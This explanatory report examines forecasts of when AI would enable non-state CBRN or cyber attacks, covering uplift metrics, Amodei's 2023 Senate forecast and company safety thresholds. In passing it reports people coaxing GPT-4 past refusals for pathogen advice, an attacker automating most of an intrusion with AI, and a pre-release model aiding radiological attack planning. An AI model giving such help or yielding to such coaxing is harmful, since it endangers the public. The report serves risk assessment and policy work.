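# When AI agents could help non-state actors carry out CBRN or cyber attacks: forecasts and their record

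## What would it mean for this capability to have arrived?

AI systems that write software and explain science can also help people who want to do harm. Since about 2023, researchers, AI companies and governments have tried to predict when that help will become large enough to matter for cyberattacks and for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Chemical weapons poison people, and biological weapons spread a disease or a toxin. Radiological weapons cause harm through radiation or contamination without a nuclear explosion, while nuclear weapons release the energy of fission or fusion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that over 100 independent experts published in February 2026, defines a cyberattack as a malicious attempt to get into a computer system, network or device, for example to steal or destroy information.

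The forecasts concern non-state actors, which UN Security Council Resolution 1540, a 2004 decision on weapons of mass destruction, defines as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any ...". The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* describes this as broader than "terrorist". Applied to hacking, it covers both extortion gangs and individuals acting alone. Forecasters often use a narrower definition. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, considered only "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five who take no direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. That excludes the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, because more than five of its members worked on its weapons, so an attack by a similar group could fulfil a forecast about non-state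 actors but not one about lone wolves.

### Answering questions and carrying out steps

A chatbot answers questions, and the user does everything else. An AI agent uses the same kind of model to pursue a goal with little human help. Software gives the model tools, such as a web browser, a memory or a command line (a window for typing instructions to a computer). The model plans a step, takes it and uses the result to plan the next. Companies safeguard both products by training models to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring use and closing the accounts of people who break the rules.

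The difference matters far more for hacking than for biology because a cyberattack takes place almost entirely on computers. An agent with a command line can attempt every stage, from picking a target and looking for a weakness to getting in, staying in, and stealing or destroying something. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one AI developer disclosed in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at the critical decisions.

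A biological attack has no equivalent, because much of the work is physical. Someone has to obtain materials, equip a laboratory, carry out delicate procedures by hand and work out why they failed. An agent can search the literature, run design software and in some settings operate laboratory equipment, but it cannot supply the manual skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory, states that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person. Specialists use the term tacit knowledge for practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to write down. An agent may therefore carry out a cyber attack itself, but it would mostly coach a person attempting a biological one. Agents could do more of the biological work if laboratories that customers run remotely through software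 become common.

### How much help, and to how many people

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with other available means, usually the internet. If a share *p*₁ of people succeed with AI and a share *p*₀ succeed without it, uplift can be the difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀, or the ratio, *p*₁ / *p*₀. These two measures can differ widely.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
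|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 2 points | 3.0 | 20 |
| 30% | 32% | 2 points | 1.07 | 20 |

If equally many people try, each row represents the same number of extra attacks. But the rows differ in how far they depart from what defenders prepared for, since a rise from 1% to 3% triples the number of successes, while a rise from 30% to 32% adds about 7%. The same ratio applies to the overall chance of success when an attack has several steps. If an attacker must make a weapon, avoid the police and then release it effectively, the overall chance is the product of the chances at each stage, so tripling one of them triples the overall chance, even if it is small.

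Uplift also depends on whose ability rises. Novice uplift lets untrained people do what trained people can do, while expert uplift lets trained people do more than they otherwise could. Researchers still dispute which is greater, and early evidence did little to settle the question. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biology experts and 50 students completed a set of research tasks. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. On a ten-point accuracy scale, scores were 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for experts and 0.25 points higher for students, but neither difference was statistically significant. The two groups were also hard to compare because the experts had a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version and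 spent time trying to get round its refusals.

Researchers disagree about who counts as a novice. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, required participants in its biology group to have passed at least one relevant college course but excluded anyone who had finished a biology degree. Righetti still counts a person with an undergraduate degree as a non-expert, which would include the recent biology graduates that the Amazon study excluded.

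The line matters because the groups on either side differ so much in size. Righetti estimated how many people worldwide have both the education and the money to try to make a virus, and what share of them could succeed in a laboratory. Righetti then considered a hypothetical future AI good enough to coach them. Multiplying those central estimates gives the last column of the table.

| Group | People | Could succeed now | Could succeed with AI | Difference | Ratio | People added |
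|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 2 | 30,000 |
| Graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 10 points | 11 | 2 million |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 points | 10 | 1.8 million |

PhDs gain the most percentage points but add by far the fewest capable people. Almost nobody in any group would want to do this. Righetti guesses that 0.3 in a million capable PhDs would try in a given year, and a smaller share of the other groups. On Righetti's central figures, PhDs account for about 70% of the expected successful attempts today, but with AI coaching, science graduates account for a little over 60%. The yearly chance that a lone wolf causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. These figures are judgements that depend on other judgements, and the 90% range around the higher figure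 runs from 0.15% to 13%, so its bottom end is the same as today's central estimate. The model also leaves out most of the effect of expert uplift, where AI might let the most skilled people make something that nobody can make now, so Righetti suggests reading the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk.

### Five dates

A forecast that AI will "enable" such attacks by a certain year could refer to any of five events, and years may separate them.

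| Event | What would establish its date |
|---|---|
| **Ability in tests.** A model first gives this help under controlled conditions. | A trial with a comparison group, or an agent that completes a whole attack on a simulated network, with safeguards switched off |
| **Guarded release.** A company offers such a model to the public behind safeguards. | The release date, plus test results for that same model |
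| **Unguarded access.** Outsiders can get the ability without effective safeguards. | Independent testers who repeat the result on a model that anyone can download, or on a guarded one whose safeguards they can reliably defeat |
| **First use.** A non-state actor gets real help from it in preparing or carrying out an attack. | Account records, seized devices or court evidence that identify the actor and what the AI contributed |
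| **Serious harm.** | Deaths or losses above a level that the forecaster fixed in advance, with good reason to think they would not have happened without AI |

The Amazon study shows that a company can have a model with this ability without releasing it. Gupta and colleagues tested a model before its release and found that it gave non-experts material help in planning radiological attacks. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and when the tests were repeated, the model no longer crossed that threshold. The public never received the earlier version. The study therefore confirms a forecast of "a model with this ability by 2026" but can't be cited to support a forecast of "a model with this ability on sale by 2026".

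A model may have an ability before anyone tests for it, so a positive test result gives only the latest date by which the ability could have arrived. Outsiders have sometimes built better software around a model and got more hacking skill out of it than its developer found before release. In biology, researchers cannot legally ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they set harmless laboratory procedures of similar difficulty and infer from the results whether a model could help make one. The events in the table may also happen in a different order. Anyone can download and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so a release with safeguards may become unguarded access as soon as someone removes them. Criminals may also find a use for a model before any tester does.

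First use and serious harm are hard to date in both cyber and CBRN, but for opposite reasons. Cyberattacks happen constantly, so it is hard to tell which ones AI caused. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that a rise in recorded attacks might come from AI, better detection or something else. Attackers can also use AI and gain little from it, as when a thief has a chatbot write code the thief could have written anyway.

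Biological attacks, by contrast, are so rare that years without one would be very weak evidence that AI hasn't raised the risk. If Righetti's central estimates are correct, AI has already raised the yearly chance of a lone-wolf epidemic to 1.0%. Even then, ten years without one would be about 90% likely, compared with 98.5% if AI had changed nothing.

The term "serious" also needs a numerical threshold. Most attack scenarios in the Amazon study had a goal of 100 or more casualties, while Righetti's definition of an epidemic requires more than 10,000 deaths.

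### The trouble with "meaningful"

Many forecasts and company policies depend on whether AI gives "meaningful", "material" or "significant" help, but nobody has agreed how much help that is. Amazon's safety policy, for instance, sets its threshold for CBRN weapons at "material uplift". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of such policies, criticised Amazon's for never specifying what counts as material. In 2024, OpenAI conceded that it did not know how large a gain would merit serious concern.

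Gupta and colleagues have since offered an explicit rule for when uplift is material. They had 527 non-experts write attack plans, some with the model and some with an ordinary search engine, and specialists scored the plans without knowing which were which. Uplift was material if the model's users scored higher on at least one measure, by a margin that was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the measure's full range. Both conditions had to hold for plans people wrote from scratch and for plans they revised.

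This threshold is clear, but it excludes some large relative increases. On a scale from 0 to 100%, a tenth of the range is ten percentage points, so a rise from 1% to 3% would not count. Neither would the tenfold rise that Righetti imagines for the largest group, even though it would add 1.8 million capable people.

The answer also depends on statistical conventions. OpenAI reported no significant effect after correcting for multiple comparisons, but noted that the gain would have been significant had it tested total accuracy alone. It also pointed out that standard methods guard against false positives, when missing a real effect may be the more harmful mistake here. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), by contrast, recommends a stricter threshold for announcing a new causal effect, a significance level of 0.5% compared with the 5% used in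 the Amazon study.

The baseline for measuring uplift is also unclear. According to the same guidelines, leading organisations define uplift in conflicting ways, and many capability thresholds do not specify whether the people in the comparison already have AI. If they do, each new model is compared with the last one, so measured uplift can shrink even as the absolute danger grows.

The same forecast can therefore seem both right and wrong. Someone might have predicted in 2024 that by mid-2026 AI would meaningfully help non-experts plan a chemical attack. In the Amazon study, specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical cases, which suggests the forecast was right. But with the same model and the same volunteers, the study also found that people with the model did not write materially better chemical plans than people with a search engine, which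 suggests it was wrong. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so a reader who took "help" to mean help with an actual attack would conclude that the study had not tested the forecast.

A forecast can avoid this only by defining its terms in advance. Righetti did so for laboratory skill. Under that definition, a randomised trial must show that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can complete a specified virus-making procedure from start to finish within three months. People who otherwise disagree could bet on this and agree on who won, but the result would establish only when the ability appeared in tests.

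## How do forecasters arrive at a date?

After choosing which event to predict, a forecaster has to estimate a year from present evidence. Most forecasts of AI-assisted attacks do this in one of five ways or a mixture of them.

### Five methods

The simplest method is to extend a trend. A forecaster needs a measure of ability that has grown steadily, its doubling time, and the level at which the ability would become dangerous. If the measure is *L* today, doubles every *D* months, and the dangerous level is *M*, it would reach that level in *D* × log₂(*M* / *L*) months. For example, a sixteenfold gap would take four doublings to close, or two years at six months per doubling. Forecasts about hacking agents use the time horizon as the measure, which is the length of task that a model can complete.

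Nobody knows how well a model must score before it would help a real attacker, so forecasters usually guess the danger level. In the example, a guess four times too low moves the date by only one year, while a doubling time twice as long as assumed moves it by two. It is worse to choose a measure that leaves out something attackers need, such as manual skill, because then no score on it can show that a model would help them.

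A trend forecast can also be wrong even when its main assumptions are sound. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back at a well-known forecast of human-level AI that a researcher named Cotra derived from trends in computing power. (The "bio" refers to comparisons with biology, such as the brain, not to weapons.) According to the post, the forecast went wrong even though progress since 2020 did come from computing power and Cotra's guesses about how much of it human-level AI would need still look plausible.

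AI companies mostly compare their models' test results with a threshold. A company decides what level of ability it considers dangerous and estimates how much models could improve before the next round of tests. It then sets an alarm level at least that far below the dangerous one. Once a model passes the alarm level, the company infers that this model or the next could be dangerous, so the method can only forecast a short way ahead. Companies were already gathering such test results in 2023. Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD*, told a Senate forum that the consultancy Gryphon Scientific had worked with AI developers since February of that year on projects including controlled experiments, tests designed for repeated use, and red-teaming, in which experts play the attacker.

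The weak point here is again where the dangerous level is set. Anthropic tested how much its model Claude Opus 4 could help a hypothetical attacker acquire a biological weapon. Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk* repeats a complaint from the research group Epoch AI that the origin of Anthropic's thresholds is unclear. Treating a company's alarm as the date the danger arrives also tends to put that date too early, because a company that leaves a safety margin will usually raise the alarm before the danger exists.

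Where no good measure exists, forecasters can ask people. The organisers of a survey write a question with a deadline and put it to specialists, superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions) or both. Each person answers with a probability or a year, and the organisers usually report the median. A conditional forecast splits the question in two, asking for the chance of an attack if AI reaches some ability and the chance if it doesn't. The overall chance is then

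P(attack) = P(attack | ability) × P(ability) + P(attack | no ability) × P(no ability).

Suppose a panel puts the risk of an attack at 4% if AI gains a certain ability by the deadline and 1% if it doesn't, and gives the ability an even chance of arriving by then. The overall risk is then 2.5%. If the ability arrives the next month, the panel's estimate rises to 4%, even though nobody on it has changed their mind about attackers. Forecasters in surveys of this kind often misjudge when the condition will be met.

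Surveys also depend on who writes the questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a joint review with two other groups, checked a survey's forecasts of one year of AI progress. The survey served partly to track a particular view of the future, in which AI speeds up AI research and so brings a range of dangers. Because the deadline was short, the reviewers could check the answers soon afterwards, which is seldom possible for questions about rare attacks.

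Another approach is to model the barriers an attacker must get past. The forecaster estimates how many people would try and what share would clear each barrier, then multiplies these numbers to get a yearly risk. Righetti's estimate of lone-wolf epidemics works this way. To get a date, the forecaster can assume a year in which AI lowers one of the barriers, or convert the risk into an average wait, which is 100 years for a constant risk of 1% a year.

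These models fail most easily when they treat the barriers as independent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, that the ability and the wish to cause a plague may be negatively correlated, because a person with the skill is probably a molecular biologist with a good career to lose. If so, multiplying the share of people who are able by the share who are willing overstates the risk today. It also understates how much the risk would grow if AI gave the skill to people who already had the wish. Righetti guessed the opposite, that capable PhDs would be more likely to try than other capable people, and there is almost no data to show which view is right.

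Finally, governments ask their intelligence agencies for forecasts. Analysts use secret and public sources to assess what particular groups want, what they can do and what they have tried. They then judge how this would change as AI tools improve over a period fixed beforehand, and state the result in words with set meanings. Under US intelligence standards, for example, "likely" means 55% to 80%. Readers tend to quote the end of the period as the predicted date, although the analysts may have chosen it only because it suited planners. Outsiders cannot check the evidence, and the method is weakest on people no agency is watching, who would probably include an untrained loner with a new AI tool.

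### What Amodei told the Senate

Amodei's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 is a useful example because it was an early forecast of when the danger would arrive, and that date has now passed. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (Amodei, 2023) draws on a six-month study that Anthropic ran with biosecurity experts. Certain steps in using biology to cause harm require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. The study found that the AI models of the time could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei deliberately gave only a general account of the findings and offered senators a private briefing. The public version includes no scores, count of steps or comparison with earlier models.

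Amodei based the pace of progress on separate trends in chips and algorithms. He described the power of an AI system as roughly the product of the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. He said the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Amodei did not multiply these figures in the testimony, but together they imply that power was growing roughly 6- to 20-fold a year.

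| Growth factor | At the slowest rates | At the fastest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips, per year | 2 | 5 |
| Chip speed, per year | 1.4 | 2 |
| Algorithms, per year | 2 | 2 |
| **Combined, after one year** | 5.7 | 20 |
| **Combined, after two years** | 32 | 400 |
| **Combined, after three years** | 181 | 8,000 |

Amodei based his forecast on this. He said a "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems of two to three years later suggested "a substantial risk" that AI could supply all the missing pieces, unless companies and governments set up suitable guardrails first. AI that supplied them would greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large biological attack.

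Amodei's forecast therefore extrapolated a trend from a test result, but it did not define the level of capability that would be dangerous. His testimony did not connect a 32-fold or 8,000-fold increase in training power with the number of missing steps a model could supply. Without that link, the same growth rates would fit a forecast of one year or of six. The study also supplied only one observation in biology, so the rate of progress had to be taken from growth in computing. As an example of how quickly AI could surprise people, Amodei cited jokes, which chatbots had learned to tell well within two years.

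Amodei had already used the interval of two to three years earlier in the testimony. He first urged Congress to make policy for the technology of two to three years ahead, then defined "medium-term" risks as the ones expected in that period, and only then turned to biology. The date therefore looks at least partly like a planning horizon. It was still an informed judgement, since Amodei had helped document the trend at OpenAI and knew the private results, but it did not come from the arithmetic that accompanied it.

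Amodei's wording also changed during the hearing. *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official Senate Judiciary Committee record, shows that Amodei's spoken statement left out the condition about guardrails. Later, Amodei called biological risks "likely to come in 2 to 3 years", a much stronger claim than a substantial risk. Near the end, while pressing Congress to act fast, Amodei named 2025 and 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024". The subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, had opened the session by saying that several witnesses expected the most severe biological dangers in two years. People may therefore remember quite different versions of the forecast.

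### How the forecast turned out

Amodei's forecast of two to three years from the hearing gives a window of July 2025 to July 2026. He can be read as predicting that by then there would be a substantial risk that models could supply the missing steps or, more strongly, that models would supply them.

The weak reading is hard to prove wrong because "substantial" has no number. Forecasters often score a probability with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. If the models never supplied the steps, a forecast of 20% would score 0.04, which is good, while a forecast of 70% would score 0.49, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always answering 50%. "Substantial" could fairly mean either. At most, one can check whether informed people still took the possibility seriously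 once the window opened.

In mid-2025 Anthropic decided to release Claude Opus 4 only with stronger safeguards. According to Amodei, the company's measurements suggested that models might be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. Halfway through the forecast window, he believed that models without safeguards were probably close to being able to help a science graduate with no biology degree through the whole process of making a biological weapon.

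Amodei is judging his own forecast here, using tests that Anthropic designed. The essay's account of earlier years also seems too confident in places. Amodei says that by the end of 2023 models were clearly providing information that Google could not for some steps, but OpenAI's trial with GPT-4, published in 2024, found no statistically significant gain. However, Anthropic had a commercial reason not to find danger, because the filters it added in response account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models.

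Evidence from outside Anthropic also supports the weak reading. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices problems relevant to biosecurity that could be solved on a computer. Novices with access to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). These tasks are fairly close to what Amodei meant by missing pieces, which were matters of knowledge and expertise more than manual skill.

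The strong reading did worse. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe a laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They ran it from June to August 2025, just as the window opened, and 5.2% of novices with AI finished the core tasks, against 6.6% of those with only the internet. The models' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous answers) were switched off, so they cannot explain the result. Using data from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a doubling but not a tripling, though Anthropic was measuring different things.

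*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later reanalysis of the transcripts by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, found that the models had often given wrong advice, even on a step that took place entirely on a computer. This undercuts a possible defence of the strong reading, that Amodei had promised knowledge and the novices lacked manual skill. In the summer of 2025, models were still failing to provide the knowledge that the forecast was about. But the reanalysis also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

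The weak reading therefore held up, and the strong one was false at the start of the window. It is harder to judge whether the strong reading had become true by July 2026. In January 2026 Amodei still described the point as approaching rather than reached, and fewer errors in the advice do not by themselves show that a novice could finish the work.

### Two witnesses who gave no date

The two computer scientists who testified beside Amodei both thought the problem had already begun. Bengio (2023), a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, wrote in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* that deliberately using AI to cause harm was "already a possibility with present systems". Bengio noted that non-experts had coaxed GPT-4 into giving advice on dangerous pathogens, and expected future systems to lower the barrier to misuse further. The only capability Bengio gave a date for was human-level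 AI, which was put at a few years to a couple of decades away. When asked about timing at the hearing, Bengio replied that "research is impossible to predict", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee record.

Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, likewise listed biosecurity among the new risks that were appearing almost weekly, but gave no year. Russell, who teaches at Berkeley, thought that human-level AI still needed several conceptual breakthroughs and that these were very hard to predict. He gave an example from physics. In September 1933 Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning and then thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell concluded that it is far better to prepare now and have time to spare than to prepare too late. However,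 the first atomic bomb came twelve years after Szilard's idea, so a forecaster who warned of the danger that day would have been correct in principle but well ahead of the weapon itself.

Bengio and Russell made a bolder claim about the present than Amodei, whose company had studied the matter for six months and reported only "nascent" signs. Their claim was also vaguer, because almost any help from a chatbot would make harmful use a "possibility". Only Amodei gave a date for when AI would make biological attacks easier, so only he could be wrong about it, which made the date of some use to the senators. Having a date let him compare the two to three years before the "very scary applications" with the five to seven years that new factories might take, when the discussion turned to moving chip production to the United States, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee record.

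### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Amodei hoped that the danger would not materialise. In his testimony, he asked Congress to secure the supply of chips and models, require safety tests before release, and fund research on measurement. By then, Anthropic had trained its models to be less likely to answer harmful biology questions, and in mid-2025 it added a filter that detects and blocks output related to biological weapons. If people respond to the forecast with such measures and the measures prevent attacks, anyone who scores it by counting attacks will mark it wrong.

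A year without an attack is weak evidence that AI models aren't dangerous, because attacks are so rare, and safeguards make it weaker. Suppose, for illustration, that dangerous models without safeguards would create a 5% yearly chance of a major biological attack, and that good safeguards would cut this to 1%. The chance of a year without an attack is then 95% if the models are dangerous and unguarded, 99% if they are dangerous and guarded, and 100% if they are not dangerous. Someone who began by thinking these three cases equally likely would, after a year without an attack, put them at 32%, 34% and 34%.

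Even without safeguards, there would probably be a delay between when an attack becomes widely possible and when one happens. Amodei would bet against an immediate attack, because a biological attack may infect the attacker and takes months of patience that most disturbed people do not have. He worries about the risk added up over several years and millions of people, so he too would predict a first year without an attack.

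The forecast in the written testimony is even harder to score because it assumed a world without appropriate guardrails. That condition was only partly met: according to Amodei, some other companies installed filters like Anthropic's and some did not. One way around this is to test models without safeguards, as Hong and colleagues did when they ran their trial without safety classifiers. The result shows how much help the models would provide in the world the forecast described.

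Blocked attempts are another possible source of evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had stopped scientists from using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, puts the number of cases at five. A tally of attacks would leave out all five. But they would not prove Amodei right, because the users were scientists and he had feared that AI would enable people without the expertise. Research that could support a weapon may also have a peaceful purpose. And, as with recorded cyberattacks, the number of cases depends partly on how hard anyone looks.

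When a predicted attack doesn't happen, the forecaster can claim that the warning helped prevent it, and sometimes that is true. Forecasters can rule out this excuse in advance by naming a test to run with the safeguards off and a result that would show the forecast was wrong. Amodei did not name a test or such a result in 2023.

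## When did AI companies judge that their models had reached dangerous levels?

Several AI companies now define dangerous levels of ability in advance, which Amodei did not do in 2023. Anthropic published its first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent evaluator METR, lists nine companies that have set such thresholds, including Google DeepMind. The dates on which companies announced that a model had reached a threshold are the closest thing to an official record of when dangerous AI arrived. But each is the date of a company's decision, which may come well before a model has the ability in question.

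### What the thresholds require

| Company | Help for novices | Help for experts | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** (July 2026) | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new chemical and biological weapons | No threshold in its main policy |
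| **OpenAI** (since April 2025) | *High:* give novices meaningful help in creating known severe biological or chemical threats | *Critical:* help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without a person | *High:* remove bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating at scale. *Critical:* break into many well-defended systems unaided |
| **Google DeepMind** (September 2025) | Give actors with low to medium resources enough CBRN help to add expected harm on a severe scale | No separate level | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |

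Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines the two levels that the company's test reports call CB-1 and CB-2. CB-2 concerns weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches CB-2 if it lets a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, do what would require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists if the best AI available were that of 2023. Many other thresholds don't specify a baseline.

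OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeats the company's two alternative conditions for the Critical level in hacking. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Neither condition refers to the user's skill. A novice can supply a goal as easily as an expert can, so the distinction between helping novices and helping experts matters less here than in biology.

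Anthropic assesses hacking under a framework separate from its main policy, which it published because of a Californian law. Anthropic says this framework sorts models into tiers for cyber offence and for CBRN. The company has also restricted models because of their hacking abilities. In June 2026 it launched two versions of one model, releasing Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that misuse of these abilities "could" cause serious damage. Anthropic plainly thinks its models are dangerous in this respect, but its main policy provides no cyber date to compare with OpenAI's.

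OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but its current category covers only biological and chemical ones. Anthropic's main policy has narrowed in the same way. OpenAI concentrates on biological threats because it thinks they could be more severe than chemical ones.

### The wording has moved

Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and some of the changes affect how to interpret the dates of the company's judgments about its models. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could substantially uplift the CBRN programmes of moderately resourced states. A model could meet it by, for example, substantially accelerating existing work. Under the current version, a model must instead be able to functionally replace a rare specialist, which is a harder test to meet.

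The latest revision of this threshold took effect on 26 May 2026 and was meant "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later the company released Mythos 5 and judged that it did not cross CB-2. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under the 2025 wording, that capability might have been enough to cross the threshold. The older threshold concerned state programmes, so the two are not strictly comparable, and nothing indicates that Anthropic changed the text to get a particular result. But 2025 forecasts about Anthropic's upper threshold concerned one that was easier to cross than CB-2.

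The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed too. Until February 2026, Anthropic committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot follow the recommendations alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. For CB-1, little changes in practice, because Anthropic still plans to maintain or improve its existing safeguards.

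### Being unable to say no

Tests often don't show clearly whether a model has an ability, so a company needs a rule for unclear results. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could keep its ordinary safeguards only if it could make the case that a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise, it needed stronger safeguards, even without proof that the model was dangerous.

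Anthropic had adopted this approach in October 2024. Its 2023 policy had relied on tests chosen in advance and on a safety margin, a sixfold buffer in scale. In its first annual review, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish such a buffer. It dropped the sixfold figure after concluding that the science of testing was too immature to determine how wide the margin should be.

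Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model to get Anthropic's "AI Safety Level 3" protections, which make a model harder to misuse and its parameters harder to steal. In a trial of attack planning, people using the model scored 2.53 times as high as people without it, about half the fivefold gain that Anthropic had set as its danger level. Anthropic nonetheless said that it could not clearly rule out the risk, although it had done so for every earlier model.

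In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse and act for the user, as High in biology. OpenAI kept the safeguards on when it released GPT-5 the next month, though it wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

This makes sense as a safety policy, but it makes the dates when companies acted a misleading record of when models became dangerous. Suppose releasing a dangerous model without strong safeguards would be 20 times as bad as the burden of adding them. Safeguards are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 5%. A company that estimated that chance accurately and always added safeguards when it reached 10% would do so before its models were dangerous nine times out of ten.

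Anthropic's decision in May 2025 may have come before the ability itself arrived, so May 2025 is a poor date for its arrival. In a laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues began in June 2025, novices with AI were no more likely to finish the core tasks than novices with the internet. The trial does not show that Anthropic made a mistake, because the company's threshold covers planning as well as laboratory work and its safeguards were supposed to come on early.

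Anthropic's language has since become firmer. In April 2026, about eleven months after saying "we cannot rule it out", the company thought that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's test results for the model. By September, Anthropic said outright that Mythos 5.1 had the CB-1 ability, meaning that it "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background" make a known weapon. OpenAI's language on biology has not become firmer in the same way. In September 2026, fourteen months after ChatGPT agent, it was still treating its newest model as High as a precaution.

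### How much warning the companies gave

| Threshold | Warning that it was near | First model treated as reaching it | Interval | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | February 2025 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 3 months | Reached (Mythos 5.1, September 2026) |
| Anthropic, new weapons | June 2026 | None | – | Not reached (Mythos 5.2, November 2026) |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | April and June 2025 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 1 to 3 months | High as a precaution (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
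| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | – | None | – | Not reached (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | December 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 2 months | Exceeded |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | 27 days | Reached |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Mid-2025 | None by November 2025 | – | Not reached (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025) |
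| Google DeepMind, CBRN | August 2025 | None by November 2025 | – | Not reached (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025) |

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it warned of a substantial probability that its next model would need the stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had begun preparing for these safeguards before any model required them. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and in June it described its preparations.

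OpenAI based its first cyber warning on a steep rise in scores. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking contest in which players break into practice systems, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach a High rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it deployed the first model it treated this way in February 2026. TokenFeed's *OpenAI's fastest model is now a biosecurity concern* later reported that GPT-5.5 Instant was the first of OpenAI's quick, low-cost models to be rated High in both biology and cyber.

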